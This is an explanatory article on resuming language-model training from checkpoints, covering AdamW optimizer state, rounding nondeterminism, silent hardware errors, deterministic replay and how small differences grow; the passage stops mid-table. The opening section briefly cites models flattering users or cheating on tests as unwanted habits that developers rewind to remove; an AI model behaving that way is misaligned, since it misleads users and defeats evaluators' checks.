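# Resuming AI training from an earlier checkpoint: nondeterminism, path dependence and whether the same failure returns

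## What a checkpoint stores and what it means to resume from it

Developers train a large language model in small steps, often hundreds of thousands of them, and at intervals they save a copy of the run to disk, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints are usually used to recover from hardware failures. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs), the system had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of pretraining performance. After such a failure, training resumes from the latest checkpoint.

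Developers also deliberately resume from a checkpoint saved before a problem appeared, such as a sharp rise in training error or an unwanted habit like flattering users or cheating on tests. Whether the problem returns depends partly on how much of the original run the new one repeats. "Repeating a run" can mean several different things, which are easier to tell apart after looking at what happens in a single training step.

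### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training step starts with a batch, a set of passages from the training data. The computer runs the batch through the model and computes the loss, a single number measuring how badly the model predicted those passages. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a little in the direction opposite its gradient lowers the loss on that batch.

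Gradients from single batches are noisy, so the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) smooths them first. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced AdamW, an optimizer in wide use for language models. It keeps two running averages for every weight. Write θ for the weights and g for the gradient. In the notation of Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, a step computes, weight by weight:

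m(t+1) = β₁ · m(t) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)

v(t+1) = β₂ · v(t) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

u(t+1) = m̂(t+1) / (√v̂(t+1) + ε)

θ(t+1) = (1 − η(t) · λ) · θ(t) − η(t) · u(t+1)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the influence of old gradients fades. With Loshchilov and Hutter's defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, m averages over roughly the last ten steps and v over roughly the last thousand. The learning rate η sets the size of the update, λ shrinks all weights slightly at each step, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. The hats mark the corrected values, which after n steps are m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ⁿ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ⁿ). The correction is negligible late in training.

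Two checkpoints can hold identical weights and still take different next steps, because m and v differ. Take a single weight 10,000 steps into a run, with the default constants, and suppose the next batch gives it a gradient of 0.1. Ignoring ε and the shrinkage term, the equations give:

| What the optimizer holds on resuming | m | v | Step counter | Next u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages from a steady gradient of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.00 |
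| Averages from a steady gradient of −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | −0.80 |
| Averages lost, counter kept | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 3.16 |
| Averages kept, counter lost | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Averages and counter both lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If two runs have the same weight value and train on the same batch, but one has a history of negative gradients and the other of positive ones, the weight moves in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues therefore define the training state as the triple x = (θ, m, v) rather than the weights alone.

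If a resumed run loses the averages but keeps the counter, its first step is more than three times too large. If the gradient holds steady, the steps grow to about 6.6 times the correct size by the twelfth step before the excess subsides. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) traces real loss spikes to this mechanism. In the method it analyses, training switches some weights off and later back on, and the returning weights have empty averages after the correction has already vanished. The error depends on the constants, though, and with β₂ at 0.95 the first step would be only 0.45 times the correct size.

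### What a complete checkpoint holds

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, lists the contents of a checkpoint for a model with 166.7 billion weights. The checkpoint takes up 1,863 GiB, about two terabytes, and nearly all of that is the three equally sized arrays θ, m and v. The remaining 0.04 GiB contains the step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generators and the run's configuration.

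Leaving out m and v would shrink the file by two thirds, but *LLMTailor* (2026), which describes a tool for making smaller checkpoints, warns that this can cause large spikes or noisy updates on resuming. Some teams still keep weights-only copies. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes saving copies at an eighth of the full size, so that a run whose loss starts to diverge can restart from an earlier point with its optimizer state reset.

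Resetting the optimizer does not always hurt training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) compares two branches trained for 2,500 steps from the same checkpoint, and the branch that kept its optimizer averages ended up worse than the one that reset them. The reset branch also got a new learning-rate schedule that started at a low rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reset. Starting at a low rate makes sense after a full reset because the first u is +1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so all of those weights take a full-sized step whatever their history.

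Failures to restore the small items can be hard to notice. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models, and in five of those problems the resumed state differed from the saved one. The lost or altered items were the position in the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data, the optimizer's step count and one table of weights. None of the five raised an error, and training continued. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the only thing the optimizer failed to restore was its step count. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. The arithmetic above suggests how this can happen. If the averages are intact but the step count is back at zero, the correction is applied to mature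 averages as if they were new, which cuts the first step to about a third.

A run that loses its position in the schedule resumes with the wrong learning rate, η. In a typical schedule, η rises for a while and then falls, often to a tenth of its peak. A run that resumes near the end of training but restarts its schedule will soon take steps ten times as large as before.

Older pipelines could record the position in the data as a single number, but *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) explains why that no longer works. A modern data loader cuts documents into pieces, packs the pieces into sequences of fixed length, shuffles them in a buffer and counts how much it has drawn from each source. At any moment some sequences are half-filled and the buffer is half-used, and the loader needs both to produce the batch that would have come next. If the position is missing altogether, the run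 may train on some passages twice and skip others.

The number of GPUs matters too, because many loaders divide the data among the GPUs. In the run described in *No Second Run* (2026), the developers SII and Xinxu AI resumed with the same total batch size but a different number of parallel copies of the model, which unintentionally changed the order of the data. Böther and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights and found that, with a standard loader, resuming on a different number of GPUs altered the loss curve. With a loader that fixed the batches regardless of the hardware, the curves overlapped.

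Random-number states determine how a run shuffles its data, which source it draws from next and, in some models, which parts of the network are switched off by dropout, a technique that disables random parts during training. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, warn that two runs with different draws "diverge immediately and completely". They add that saving the seed, the number that starts the generator, is not enough to prevent this, because each type of chip has its own generator, so the same seed gives one series of numbers on an Nvidia GPU and another on an Apple one. Some training recipes use random numbers for fewer things; the Allen Institute's software, for example, does not permit dropout.

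### Four ways to resume

Liu and colleagues write training as a repeated map, which in simplified form reads

x(t+1) = T(x(t); batch, settings, noise)

where x is the training state, the settings are hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and the noise covers numerical differences that nobody planned, mostly from rounding. A complete checkpoint supplies x(t) and the places from which the batches and the settings continue. It does not supply the noise. Four cases follow, according to which inputs stay the same.

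An exact replay reproduces every step of the original run. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) achieved this for Pythia 2.8B, an open model, by fixing the software and hardware environment and recording the examples, seed, learning rate and step number for every small slice of data. On a single GPU, the replay matched all 2,775,208,960 numbers in the model and the optimizer's averages bit for bit. The method works only for runs that kept such records from the start. Donaghy and colleagues went further with OPEN-1B and made it possible to replay any single step of a large run on a different kind of machine. An exact replay is useful for diagnosing a failure that arose after the checkpoint, but it can't prevent the failure because it repeats the steps that led to it.

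An uncontrolled rerun keeps the state, the batches and the settings but lets the noise vary. A restart after a hardware fault usually keeps no more than this. A rerun from the first step can also be uncontrolled. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated another group's run from its published seed, which fixed the initial weights and the order of the data but not the hardware and software.

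In the third case, training resumes with different data or a different data order. According to *COPUS* (2026), a study of batch sizes, Google's team did this with PaLM 540B, whose loss spiked roughly 20 times. They went back about 100 steps and skipped the batches around the spike. Liu and colleagues treat this as different in kind from a disturbance to the state, because a small change to the state x enters once and then passes through the same sequence of maps as the original, while a new stream of batches changes the map at every step.

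Finally, developers may change hyperparameters when they resume. The team that trained Meta's OPT models, for instance, lowered the learning rate before restarting. The restored optimizer state was built up under the old settings and may not suit the new ones. According to *COPUS*, when developers raise the batch size and the learning rate together, v still reflects the old scale of the gradients, so the steps are too large until v adjusts, and the loss briefly spikes.

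Real interventions mix these cases, because a team that skips a batch or lowers the learning rate seldom holds the noise fixed as well. If the failure doesn't return, the change may have prevented it, or the failure may have been due to chance and any rerun would have avoided it. The team can distinguish these explanations only by also running several reruns from the same checkpoint without the change.

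### What it means for a failure to return

A loss spike happens at a particular step and shows up in the training log, so a team that goes back 100 steps will soon know whether it has happened again. An unwanted disposition, by contrast, is a lasting tendency to behave in some way in some circumstances, and there may be no single step at which it appeared. It shows only when someone tests the model, possibly after several further stages of training. It also comes in degrees. If a model cheated on 30% of test tasks before the rewind and on 10% after it, whether it has the old problem or a new, milder one depends on where one draws the line. Before a team can say whether the failure has returned, it needs a fixed test and a threshold above which the failure counts as present.

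With that settled, both kinds of failure allow the same measure, the recurrence probability:

r = Pr(failure F appears | training resumes from checkpoint c under procedure P)

r is defined for a particular checkpoint and resumption procedure, so we can't say whether a failure will return without specifying both. For an exact replay from a point before the failure, r is 1. For other ways of resuming, r can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the same failure may have a high r from a late checkpoint and a low r from an early one.

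The direct way to estimate r, the recurrence probability, is to start several branches from the same checkpoint and count the failures. If three independent branches all finish without the failure, r could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten such branches, the limit is 26%. According to *No Second Run*, one full pretraining run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours over several months, and most projects can do only one at full length. Estimates of r therefore have to come mostly from short branches, less compute-intensive stages of training or smaller models, and it is uncertain in each case how well they carry over to the full run.

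### Path dependence and nondeterminism

Alignment researchers use "path dependence" to mean how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small differences in training can change how the model generalises, for instance how it acts in situations unlike its training data. Many different training runs produce similar models when it is low. Path dependence probably varies between training processes, and perhaps between behaviours of the same model.

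Path dependence is the extent to which small differences during training affect the final model, whatever their source. One source is nondeterminism, which makes runs differ even when their code, data, settings and seeds are all the same. A run can be deterministic and still highly path dependent. Repeating it exactly would always produce the same model, but swapping two batches in the first week could change which requests the final model refuses. A run can also be nondeterministic without being very path dependent. For example, rounding may give each copy of the run slightly different weights while all the copies behave alike.

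Engineers can remove the noise from a training run, though this slows training somewhat. The run is still path dependent, and removing the noise may even hide this. If a team with fully deterministic code sees the same disposition in ten replays, it has in effect observed one run. To find out whether the disposition was bound to appear, the team has to vary something between runs.

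## Why two replays of the same data differ

Most of the noise between a rerun and the original run comes from addition. A training step contains an enormous number of sums, and a computer can get a slightly different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order.

### Rounding

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. It can hold only some numbers exactly, so after each operation it rounds the result to the nearest number it can hold. In ordinary arithmetic (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c), but rounding after every addition can break this rule. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in FP16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Take a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

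(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 − 65,504 = 0

The exact value of b + c is −65,503, but FP16 numbers of this size are 32 apart. The computer therefore rounds the result back to −65,504 and loses the 1.

Training software often keeps its running totals in 32 bits (FP32), where rounding changes an ordinary result by at most about one part in 17 million. But a gradient can be a sum over millions of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and adding the terms in a different order can change its last digits. Either order is valid, but the weights end up very slightly different after the step, and the next step starts from those weights.

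### Sums inside one GPU

A GPU contains many small processors that work at the same time. To add up a long list quickly, it has each processor sum one piece, then combines the partial sums. If it always combines them in the same order, the total is always the same. Much fast code instead uses atomic additions, in which each processor adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Only one processor can update the total at a time, so no partial sum is lost, but the order of the additions depends on when each processor finishes, which varies from run to run.

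According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, nondeterminism arises mainly in the backward pass, the half of a training step that computes the gradient. One source is attention, the part of the model that lets each token draw on information from other tokens by comparing its query with their keys. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of additions is hard to control there. The usual software, FlashAttention, gives each processor a block of keys. Every processor then holds part of the gradient for the same query, and they all add their parts to one total with atomic additions.

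Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, have a second problem of this kind. During the backward pass, several GPUs write to the same area of memory on another GPU, and where each GPU's data is stored depends on when it arrives.

Other operations are less likely to differ between replays. Qiang and colleagues note that attention's forward pass usually computes each sum within a single block of work, in a fixed order. Operations that treat each number separately involve no sums. Matrix multiplication varies only if the software splits one sum over several blocks, which is rarely necessary in large training runs.

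### Sums across GPUs, and changes of hardware or software

In a large run, each GPU computes the gradient for its share of the batch, and a communication library adds the results. The software may also split single matrices or long passages of text across GPUs, which divides more of the sums. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the number of GPUs determines where each sum is divided. The library then chooses an order for combining the pieces, based on the size of the message, the number of GPUs and the layout of the network.

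In one test, Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion weights, was split over four GPUs instead of two, with nothing else changed. Repeating the run on two GPUs gave the same result bit for bit. With four GPUs, some of the model's predictions differed before training began, and the training loss then differed too. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format that makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as in the 16-bit format BF16. Teams that train in very low precision can therefore expect more noise when they resume on a different arrangement of GPUs.

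The code for a given operation can also change between launches. There are often several GPU programs, called kernels, for the same matrix multiplication, and the software picks one according to the size of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes a quick speed test. After a restart, it may pick a different kernel, which adds numbers in a different order. Software updates can have the same effect. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). A team that returns to a checkpoint from months ago would also need to have kept the old software.

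Resuming on fewer chips is common because chips fail. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that model family, describes a run in which hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. The system automatically continued with fewer groups of chips until the missing ones recovered. Each such change can alter the order of the sums unless the software prevents it. Google's guide to its training library MaxText gives an example of an ordinary crash. The system detected a failed machine at step 3,388 and resumed from the checkpoint at step 3,300. The 88 steps in between ran twice, and only the second version shaped the final model. Large runs therefore contain many short, unplanned reruns.

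Different types of chip can give different results when the software asks for the same calculation. Badash and colleagues used FP16 to multiply two lists of four numbers whose exact product is 0.002. An Nvidia A100 returned 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S returned 0.

### What a seed controls

A seed fixes only the randomness that developers deliberately put into the run. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) adds that even the random numbers a run draws can depend on how the system schedules work across machines, as well as on the seed.

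| Source of difference | Does a seed control it? | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, shuffling, dropout | Yes, with the same generator and division of work | Saved random states |
| Order of atomic additions in a GPU | No | Kernels whose result does not depend on timing |
| Order of sums across GPUs | No | The same arrangement of GPUs and a fixed combining order |
| Choice of kernel | No | Fixing the choice in advance |
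| Software version | No | Keeping the exact versions |
| Type of chip | No | Arithmetic designed to match on every chip |
| Hardware errors | No | Finding and removing the faulty chip |

AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, treats bitwise determinism as a separate goal from seeded runs, which add little overhead. Reinforcement learning adds another source of randomness because the model generates its own training text.

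### Silent hardware errors

The cases so far involve chips that work as designed, but a defective chip can also return a wrong answer without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. These errors can be far larger than rounding errors. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

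These errors are rare on any one chip, but large runs use enough chips to encounter them often. During 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues' detection system found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Similarly, *Gemini* (2023) says that Google expected such errors to affect training of its first Gemini models every week or two.

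Many of the errors are hard to spot in the training log, and most of the incidents at ByteDance did not trigger the training software's built-in alarms. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) injected faults into GPU computations and note that corruption can look like harmless numerical noise but can also cause loss spikes or make training diverge. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study, compared identical deterministic training on faulty and healthy chips and found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is.

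The basic test is to go back to a checkpoint and recompute the suspicious step to see whether the odd behaviour happens again, as Lockwood describes in *silent data corruption*. The test is much more conclusive when the software is deterministic, because the same state and batch should then give the same result down to the last bit. Any mismatch means that a chip made an error in one of the two attempts. If everything matches, the cause probably lies in the weights, the data or the code. When the software is not deterministic, the two attempts differ slightly anyway, so a small corruption can be mistaken for a rounding difference.

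Google used this test throughout the Gemini 2.5 run. Whenever a step had suspicious metrics, the system immediately repeated it and compared checksums (short fingerprints of intermediate results) from each device. The team replayed about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. In the other 94% of cases, the metrics presumably looked suspicious because of something in the training itself. Google also reports that around 4.5% of all computed steps were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model.

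A faulty chip may not make the same error twice. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, and only one run went wrong. Comparing a replay with stored checksums can still reveal the original error, because a correct replay won't match the corrupted run. But it is harder to find the faulty chip by reproducing the error. If one run in 50 goes wrong, ten test runs would all be clean about 82% of the time. Errors are also hard to provoke with standard diagnostic tests. *SDCs in the Wild*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, reports that the usual small test programs missed over 60% of defective devices at ByteDance.

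*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a faster way to find a faulty machine, called dual-phase replay. Engineers group the machines in two different ways, like the rows and columns of a grid, and run the same deterministic job on each group. The faulty machine is where the bad row and the bad column cross. For 100 machines, this takes 20 group tests instead of 100 single ones, though a fault that appears once in 50 runs may still go undetected.

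Lei and colleagues' system checks the computations during training instead. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them for the backward pass. The system can check these results with little extra computation by comparing fingerprints of the two versions. On runs with around 10,000 GPUs, the system slowed training by 0.86%.

Whether a failure caused by a faulty GPU returns depends on whether the team removes the GPU and which checkpoint it resumes from. All the faults Lei and colleagues found were permanent defects that recurred on the same devices, so a team that resumes without removing the GPU may get another error at a different step. If the team removes the GPU and resumes from a checkpoint saved before the corruption, that cause is gone. A later checkpoint may already contain the damage, because GPUs share their results at every step and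 one wrong number can soon affect weights across the cluster.

### Making a rerun exact

To get an exact replay on the same hardware and software, engineers have to remove every dependence on timing. They can do this in several ways, with different drawbacks.

The most direct way to make the result repeatable is to have the processors wait their turn to add to it. FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode that does this, and Qiang and colleagues found that the waiting lowers the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work so that fewer processors had to wait, which made the deterministic pass up to 1.28 times as fast as before. DeepSeek's engineers gave each processor its own area of memory and added up the contents in a fixed order at the end.

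*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) avoids the waiting by adding whole numbers. Before the addition starts, every processor calculates the same upper limit for the total and uses it to set the same tiny unit. Each processor then rounds its part to a whole number of these units. Adding whole numbers involves no further rounding, so the order of addition does not affect the result. On a single Nvidia H100, this deterministic backward pass ran 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic one.

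Slowing one operation slows the whole run by a smaller percentage. A 37.9% drop in throughput makes attention's backward pass take 61% longer. If that pass normally takes a tenth of the training step, the whole step takes about 6% longer. For Megatron Core, Nvidia's library for large training runs, Rhyner and colleagues list a reported overhead of only 2% for determinism across repeated runs with the same setup.

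Determinism also works at the scale of the largest runs. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic kernels throughout training, with minimal loss of speed. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) covers a run on tens of thousands of accelerators in which every computation and communication operation was deterministic. The team could rerun any training step and get bitwise-identical loss values, and it finished the training within 30 days. Lost speed is no longer a strong reason to give up exact replay, at least for teams that build their software around it.

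### From one machine to different machines

A deterministic run gives the same result every time on the same setup. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting the same bits on different hardware, such as a GPU and an ordinary processor. Fixing the order of addition does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility. Some chips compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Nvidia GPUs keep extremely small numbers by default, but Apple GPUs replace them with zero. Dividing by a whole number can also give different last digits, because Nvidia's software multiplies by the reciprocal instead.

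Badash and colleagues instead imitated the GPU. They fed test numbers to the matrix units of several Nvidia chips to find out in what order each unit adds, how it rounds and how many digits it keeps internally. In one test, part of a sum consisted of large values that should cancel to zero, and the rest consisted of tiny values. If the large values did not affect the result, the chip must have added them together first. The team used many such tests to build Hawkeye, a simulator that runs on an ordinary processor. It reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices exactly, and the only information it requires about the original hardware is which GPU did the work. However, Hawkeye covers only matrix multiplication, and a full replay must also reproduce the other sums, including those across GPUs.

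CertiSum makes the sums exact, so that adding in any order on any chip gives the same answer. This is feasible in MXFP4 because 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a 32-bit running total can usually hold their sum without rounding. This was true of 99.2% of matrix multiplication results in Rhyner and colleagues' training data. The software checks for rounding as it runs and uses slower exact arithmetic where it can't rule it out. In tests over 200 training steps, the weights and optimizer averages were identical on AMD and Nvidia chips and across different arrangements of GPUs. At the larger input sizes, steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary MXFP4.

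### OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues designed an entire pretraining run to be bitwise reproducible. They trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100 GPUs. The run took 80,957 steps over 29.5 days. Every operation used their own library of kernels, which fixes the order of addition, rounds the same way on every chip and always treats tiny numbers as zero. The random-number generator computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on which chip computes it. The training data form one numbered sequence of passages, and changing the number of GPUs changes only which GPU loads which passage.

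Engineering problems stopped the run several times, splitting it into seven segments. Each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps that the previous segment had completed. The team compared hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the data changes, to confirm that the repeated steps were identical. In this run, at least, resuming from a checkpoint reproduced the same training path exactly.

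During most of the run, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches per step, 288 in total. To check a single step, an auditor's machine starts from the published training state and works through all 288 in turn:

1. It reconstructs the six batches that the first GPU received and adds up their gradients, then does the same for the next GPU.
2. It adds the totals of the eight GPUs in each server in numerical order, as the cluster did.
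3. It combines the six servers' averages in the same pairs as the cluster, so that it rounds at the same points.
4. It applies the optimizer's update and compares the result with the published hash.

If the hashes of the batches, gradients, weights and optimizer's averages all match, the published data and code produced that step. One H100 would need more than two years to repeat the whole run at the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured, so they ask many volunteers to check different steps.

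Reproducible training on this scale was much slower than ordinary training. On one server with eight GPUs, ordinary PyTorch processed 288,000 tokens per second, 6.8 times as many as the OPEN-1B software's 42,100. On all six servers, the gap narrowed to 5.2 times, partly because the slow network reduced PyTorch's efficiency more. These figures compare 8-bit arithmetic in OPEN-1B with 16-bit arithmetic in PyTorch. When Donaghy and colleagues used their reproducible kernels with 16-bit numbers, training on one server was 12.2 times slower than with PyTorch.

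Calculating the hashes took about six more seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six servers. The hashes were for auditing, and the run would have been just as reproducible without them. Adding up gradients across the six servers in a fixed order took 2.8 seconds in a separate test, compared with 0.8 seconds for Nvidia's standard library. A team that only wants to replay its own run on its own cluster can avoid most of this overhead, because it doesn't need to get the same results on other types of chip.

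### Using an exact replay to find a cause

An exact replay reproduces the failure rather than fixing it. This lets the team rerun the same steps with more detailed measurements and find the first operation where the numbers go wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that determinism helps researchers find the numerical causes of loss spikes in this way.

The next step is usually to change one thing and see whether the failure still happens. Donaghy and colleagues did this when an early version of OPEN-1B became unstable. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient in the first block of the network grew to more than 1,000, while the other blocks trained normally. They replaced the attention kernel, the attention pattern, the order of addition, the data sampler and the learning rate, one at a time, but the instability disappeared only when they replaced the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones. The 8-bit layers store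 each weight as a multiple of a step size, and the model was learning the step sizes along with the weights. Some step sizes had become larger than the weights themselves, which left little but rounding error. Calculating the step sizes from the weights at every training step solved the problem and took about 2% of the training time.

The instability had already persisted through several changes, including a different order of addition and a different data sampler, so the last change probably did not stop it by luck. The instability was evidently likely to return as long as the 8-bit layers learned their own step sizes, so an ordinary rerun would probably have failed too.

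## How a small difference grows after the resume point

Even after a restart from a complete checkpoint, rounding often makes a rerun differ from the original run within one step. At first the difference is far too small to affect the model's behavior. Whether the rerun produces the same model depends on how that difference changes over the next thousands of steps.

### From one step to the next

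Suppose two copies of a run train on the same batches, but their weights differ by a tiny amount Δθ. Their gradients then differ slightly too, because the slope of the loss depends on the weights. The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast the slope for each weight changes as that weight or another changes. The entry for a weight paired with itself is its curvature. The other entries describe how a difference in one weight spreads to many others by changing their gradients.

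Liu and colleagues differentiate AdamW's equations to follow a very small difference through a whole step:

Δg(t) = H(t) · Δθ(t)

Δm(t+1) = β₁ · Δm(t) + (1 − β₁) · Δg(t)

Δv(t+1) = β₂ · Δv(t) + 2(1 − β₂) · g(t) · Δg(t)

Δu(t+1) = Δm̂(t+1) / (√v̂ + ε) − m̂ · Δv̂(t+1) / (2√v̂ · (√v̂ + ε)²)

Δθ(t+1) = (1 − η(t) · λ) · Δθ(t) − η(t) · Δu(t+1)

The gradient difference enters both running averages and changes the update u, which carries the difference back into the weights. The next step's Hessian then acts on the weight difference again. The averages also retain differences from earlier steps. With β₁ at 0.9, m keeps 90% of its old difference at every step.

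The weight in the earlier example has a steady gradient of 0.1, so m and √v are both 0.1. If its curvature is −50, the learning rate is 0.001 and the copies differ by 10⁻⁶ in this weight, then, ignoring all other weights, their gradients differ by 5 × 10⁻⁵. The values of u differ by about the same amount, and the weight difference grows by 5% in one step. If the steady gradient is only 0.001, √v is a hundred times smaller, so dividing by it magnifies the same gradient difference a hundred times more, and the weight difference grows almost sixfold in one step. With a curvature of +50, the weight difference would shrink by 5% in the first case. In the second, the correction would overshoot and leave a difference four times as large in the other direction. Liu and colleagues make the general point that small values of v can amplify a difference even where the loss curve looks smooth.

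These equations describe a disturbance that enters once. In an ordinary rerun, rounding adds a new difference at every step, and each one passes through all the steps that follow it. The total difference is roughly the sum of these contributions.

### The growth rate

To compare checkpoints, one needs a measure of how fast differences grow from each of them. Liu and colleagues start from the standard one in the study of chaotic systems, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Calling it Λ, to keep it apart from the λ of weight decay,

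Λ = (1/K) · ln( ‖J(t+K−1) · … · J(t) · q‖ / ‖q‖ )

Here q is the initial difference in the whole training state, which includes the weights and both averages. J(t) is the Jacobian, a matrix that combines the five equations above, so J(t) · q is the difference after one step. Multiplying q by all K matrices in turn gives the difference after K steps. The bars ‖ ‖ denote the size of a difference, and dividing the logarithm of the total growth by K gives an average per step. On average, each step multiplies a difference by e^Λ, so the difference grows when Λ is positive and shrinks when Λ is negative.

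The same checkpoint can have different values of Λ, depending on the batches, the direction of q, the number of steps and how one measures size. The choice of measure matters because weights, gradients and squared gradients have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 would make m 10 times larger and v 100 times larger, but would hardly change AdamW's steps. Liu and colleagues therefore measure relative changes: how far the weights move compared with their own size, how much the next update changes compared with its size, and by what percentage the scaling of each weight's update changes.

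The formula also assumes that the difference stays small. Its error grows with the square of the difference, so it describes the first steps after a disturbance but is of little use for predicting the difference at step 10,000.

### Two runs from the same seed

Chang and colleagues measured how quickly rounding alone separates two runs. They pretrained a model with a billion weights three times, using the same initial weights, seed, code and settings. Two runs used the same machine, and the third used a different machine with the same type of GPU. They compared two runs by dividing the distance between their weights (the square root of the sum of squared differences) by the size of one run's weights.

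After one step, the runs were 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ apart, and between 93 and 96 of the model's 99 weight arrays already differed. The training log recorded the loss to four digits, and the printed values first differed between steps 7 and 26. By step 100, the distance was 1.9 × 10⁻² for the two runs on the same machine and 2.0 × 10⁻² across machines, so moving to a different machine of the same type made almost no difference.

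The distance grew 7,600-fold in 99 steps. The average growth rate is

ln(7,600) / 99 ≈ 0.090 per step

which means an increase of about 9.4% per step, or a doubling every eight steps. This can't have continued for long. Two unrelated sets of weights of equal size are √2, or about 1.41, apart on this scale, because in a space with a billion dimensions two random directions are almost exactly at right angles. At 9.4% per step, the runs would have been that far apart by about step 150. By step 2,500, the distance would have been a number with 93 digits.

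Chang and colleagues repeated one of the published runs from its own seed for all 69,369 steps. By step 2,500, about 4% of the way through training, the rerun was already 86% as far from the original as a run with a different seed was. The figure rose to 94% by step 35,000 and was 94.4% at the end, when the rerun's distance was 1.34 and the different-seed run's was 1.42. A second rerun gave nearly the same numbers when compared with either the original or the first rerun.

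The final weights of the original and the rerun kept a weak trace of their shared starting point. The cosine between them was 0.110, compared with 0.0004 for two runs with different seeds (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The runs still predicted text about equally well. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss on held-out data stayed within 0.011 of the average of three published runs, which themselves differed from that average by up to 0.008.

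*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment that changed one randomly chosen weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows and kept everything else the same. In an image classifier and a small language model, this produced about as much variation in final performance as every other source of randomness. Small and large sources of noise can therefore have about the same effect, because most of the final difference comes from growth during training.

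### The same disturbance at two checkpoints

Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns all began at step 0, but a team that has found a failure usually resumes from a later step. Liu and colleagues tested later starting points by training a model with 77 million weights for 5,000 steps and saving a checkpoint every 500 steps. From each checkpoint, they ran two branches on the same batches. They left one branch unchanged, and in the other they shifted the weights, m or v in a random direction by a small fraction of that quantity's size, usually 10⁻⁵.

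The outcome depended strongly on the checkpoint. After 200 steps from the checkpoint at step 2,000, the difference between the two branches' updates was 0.960 times the size of an update, compared with 0.039 from the checkpoint at step 4,000. Even at 0.960, the branches were not yet moving independently. If the two updates were equally long, the angle between them was about 57 degrees, while unrelated updates would be at 90 degrees. Disturbing m or v had about as much effect as disturbing the weights.

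The differences reached the model's predictions. After the same 200 steps from step 2,000, the two branches disagreed on the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions. They gave different answers to 16.2% of multiple-choice questions. When both models wrote text by always choosing the most likely token, only 0.8% of the passages were identical. A longer comparison of 1,000 steps gave these results:

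| | From step 2,000 | From step 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance between weights | 0.39–0.40 | below 0.015 |
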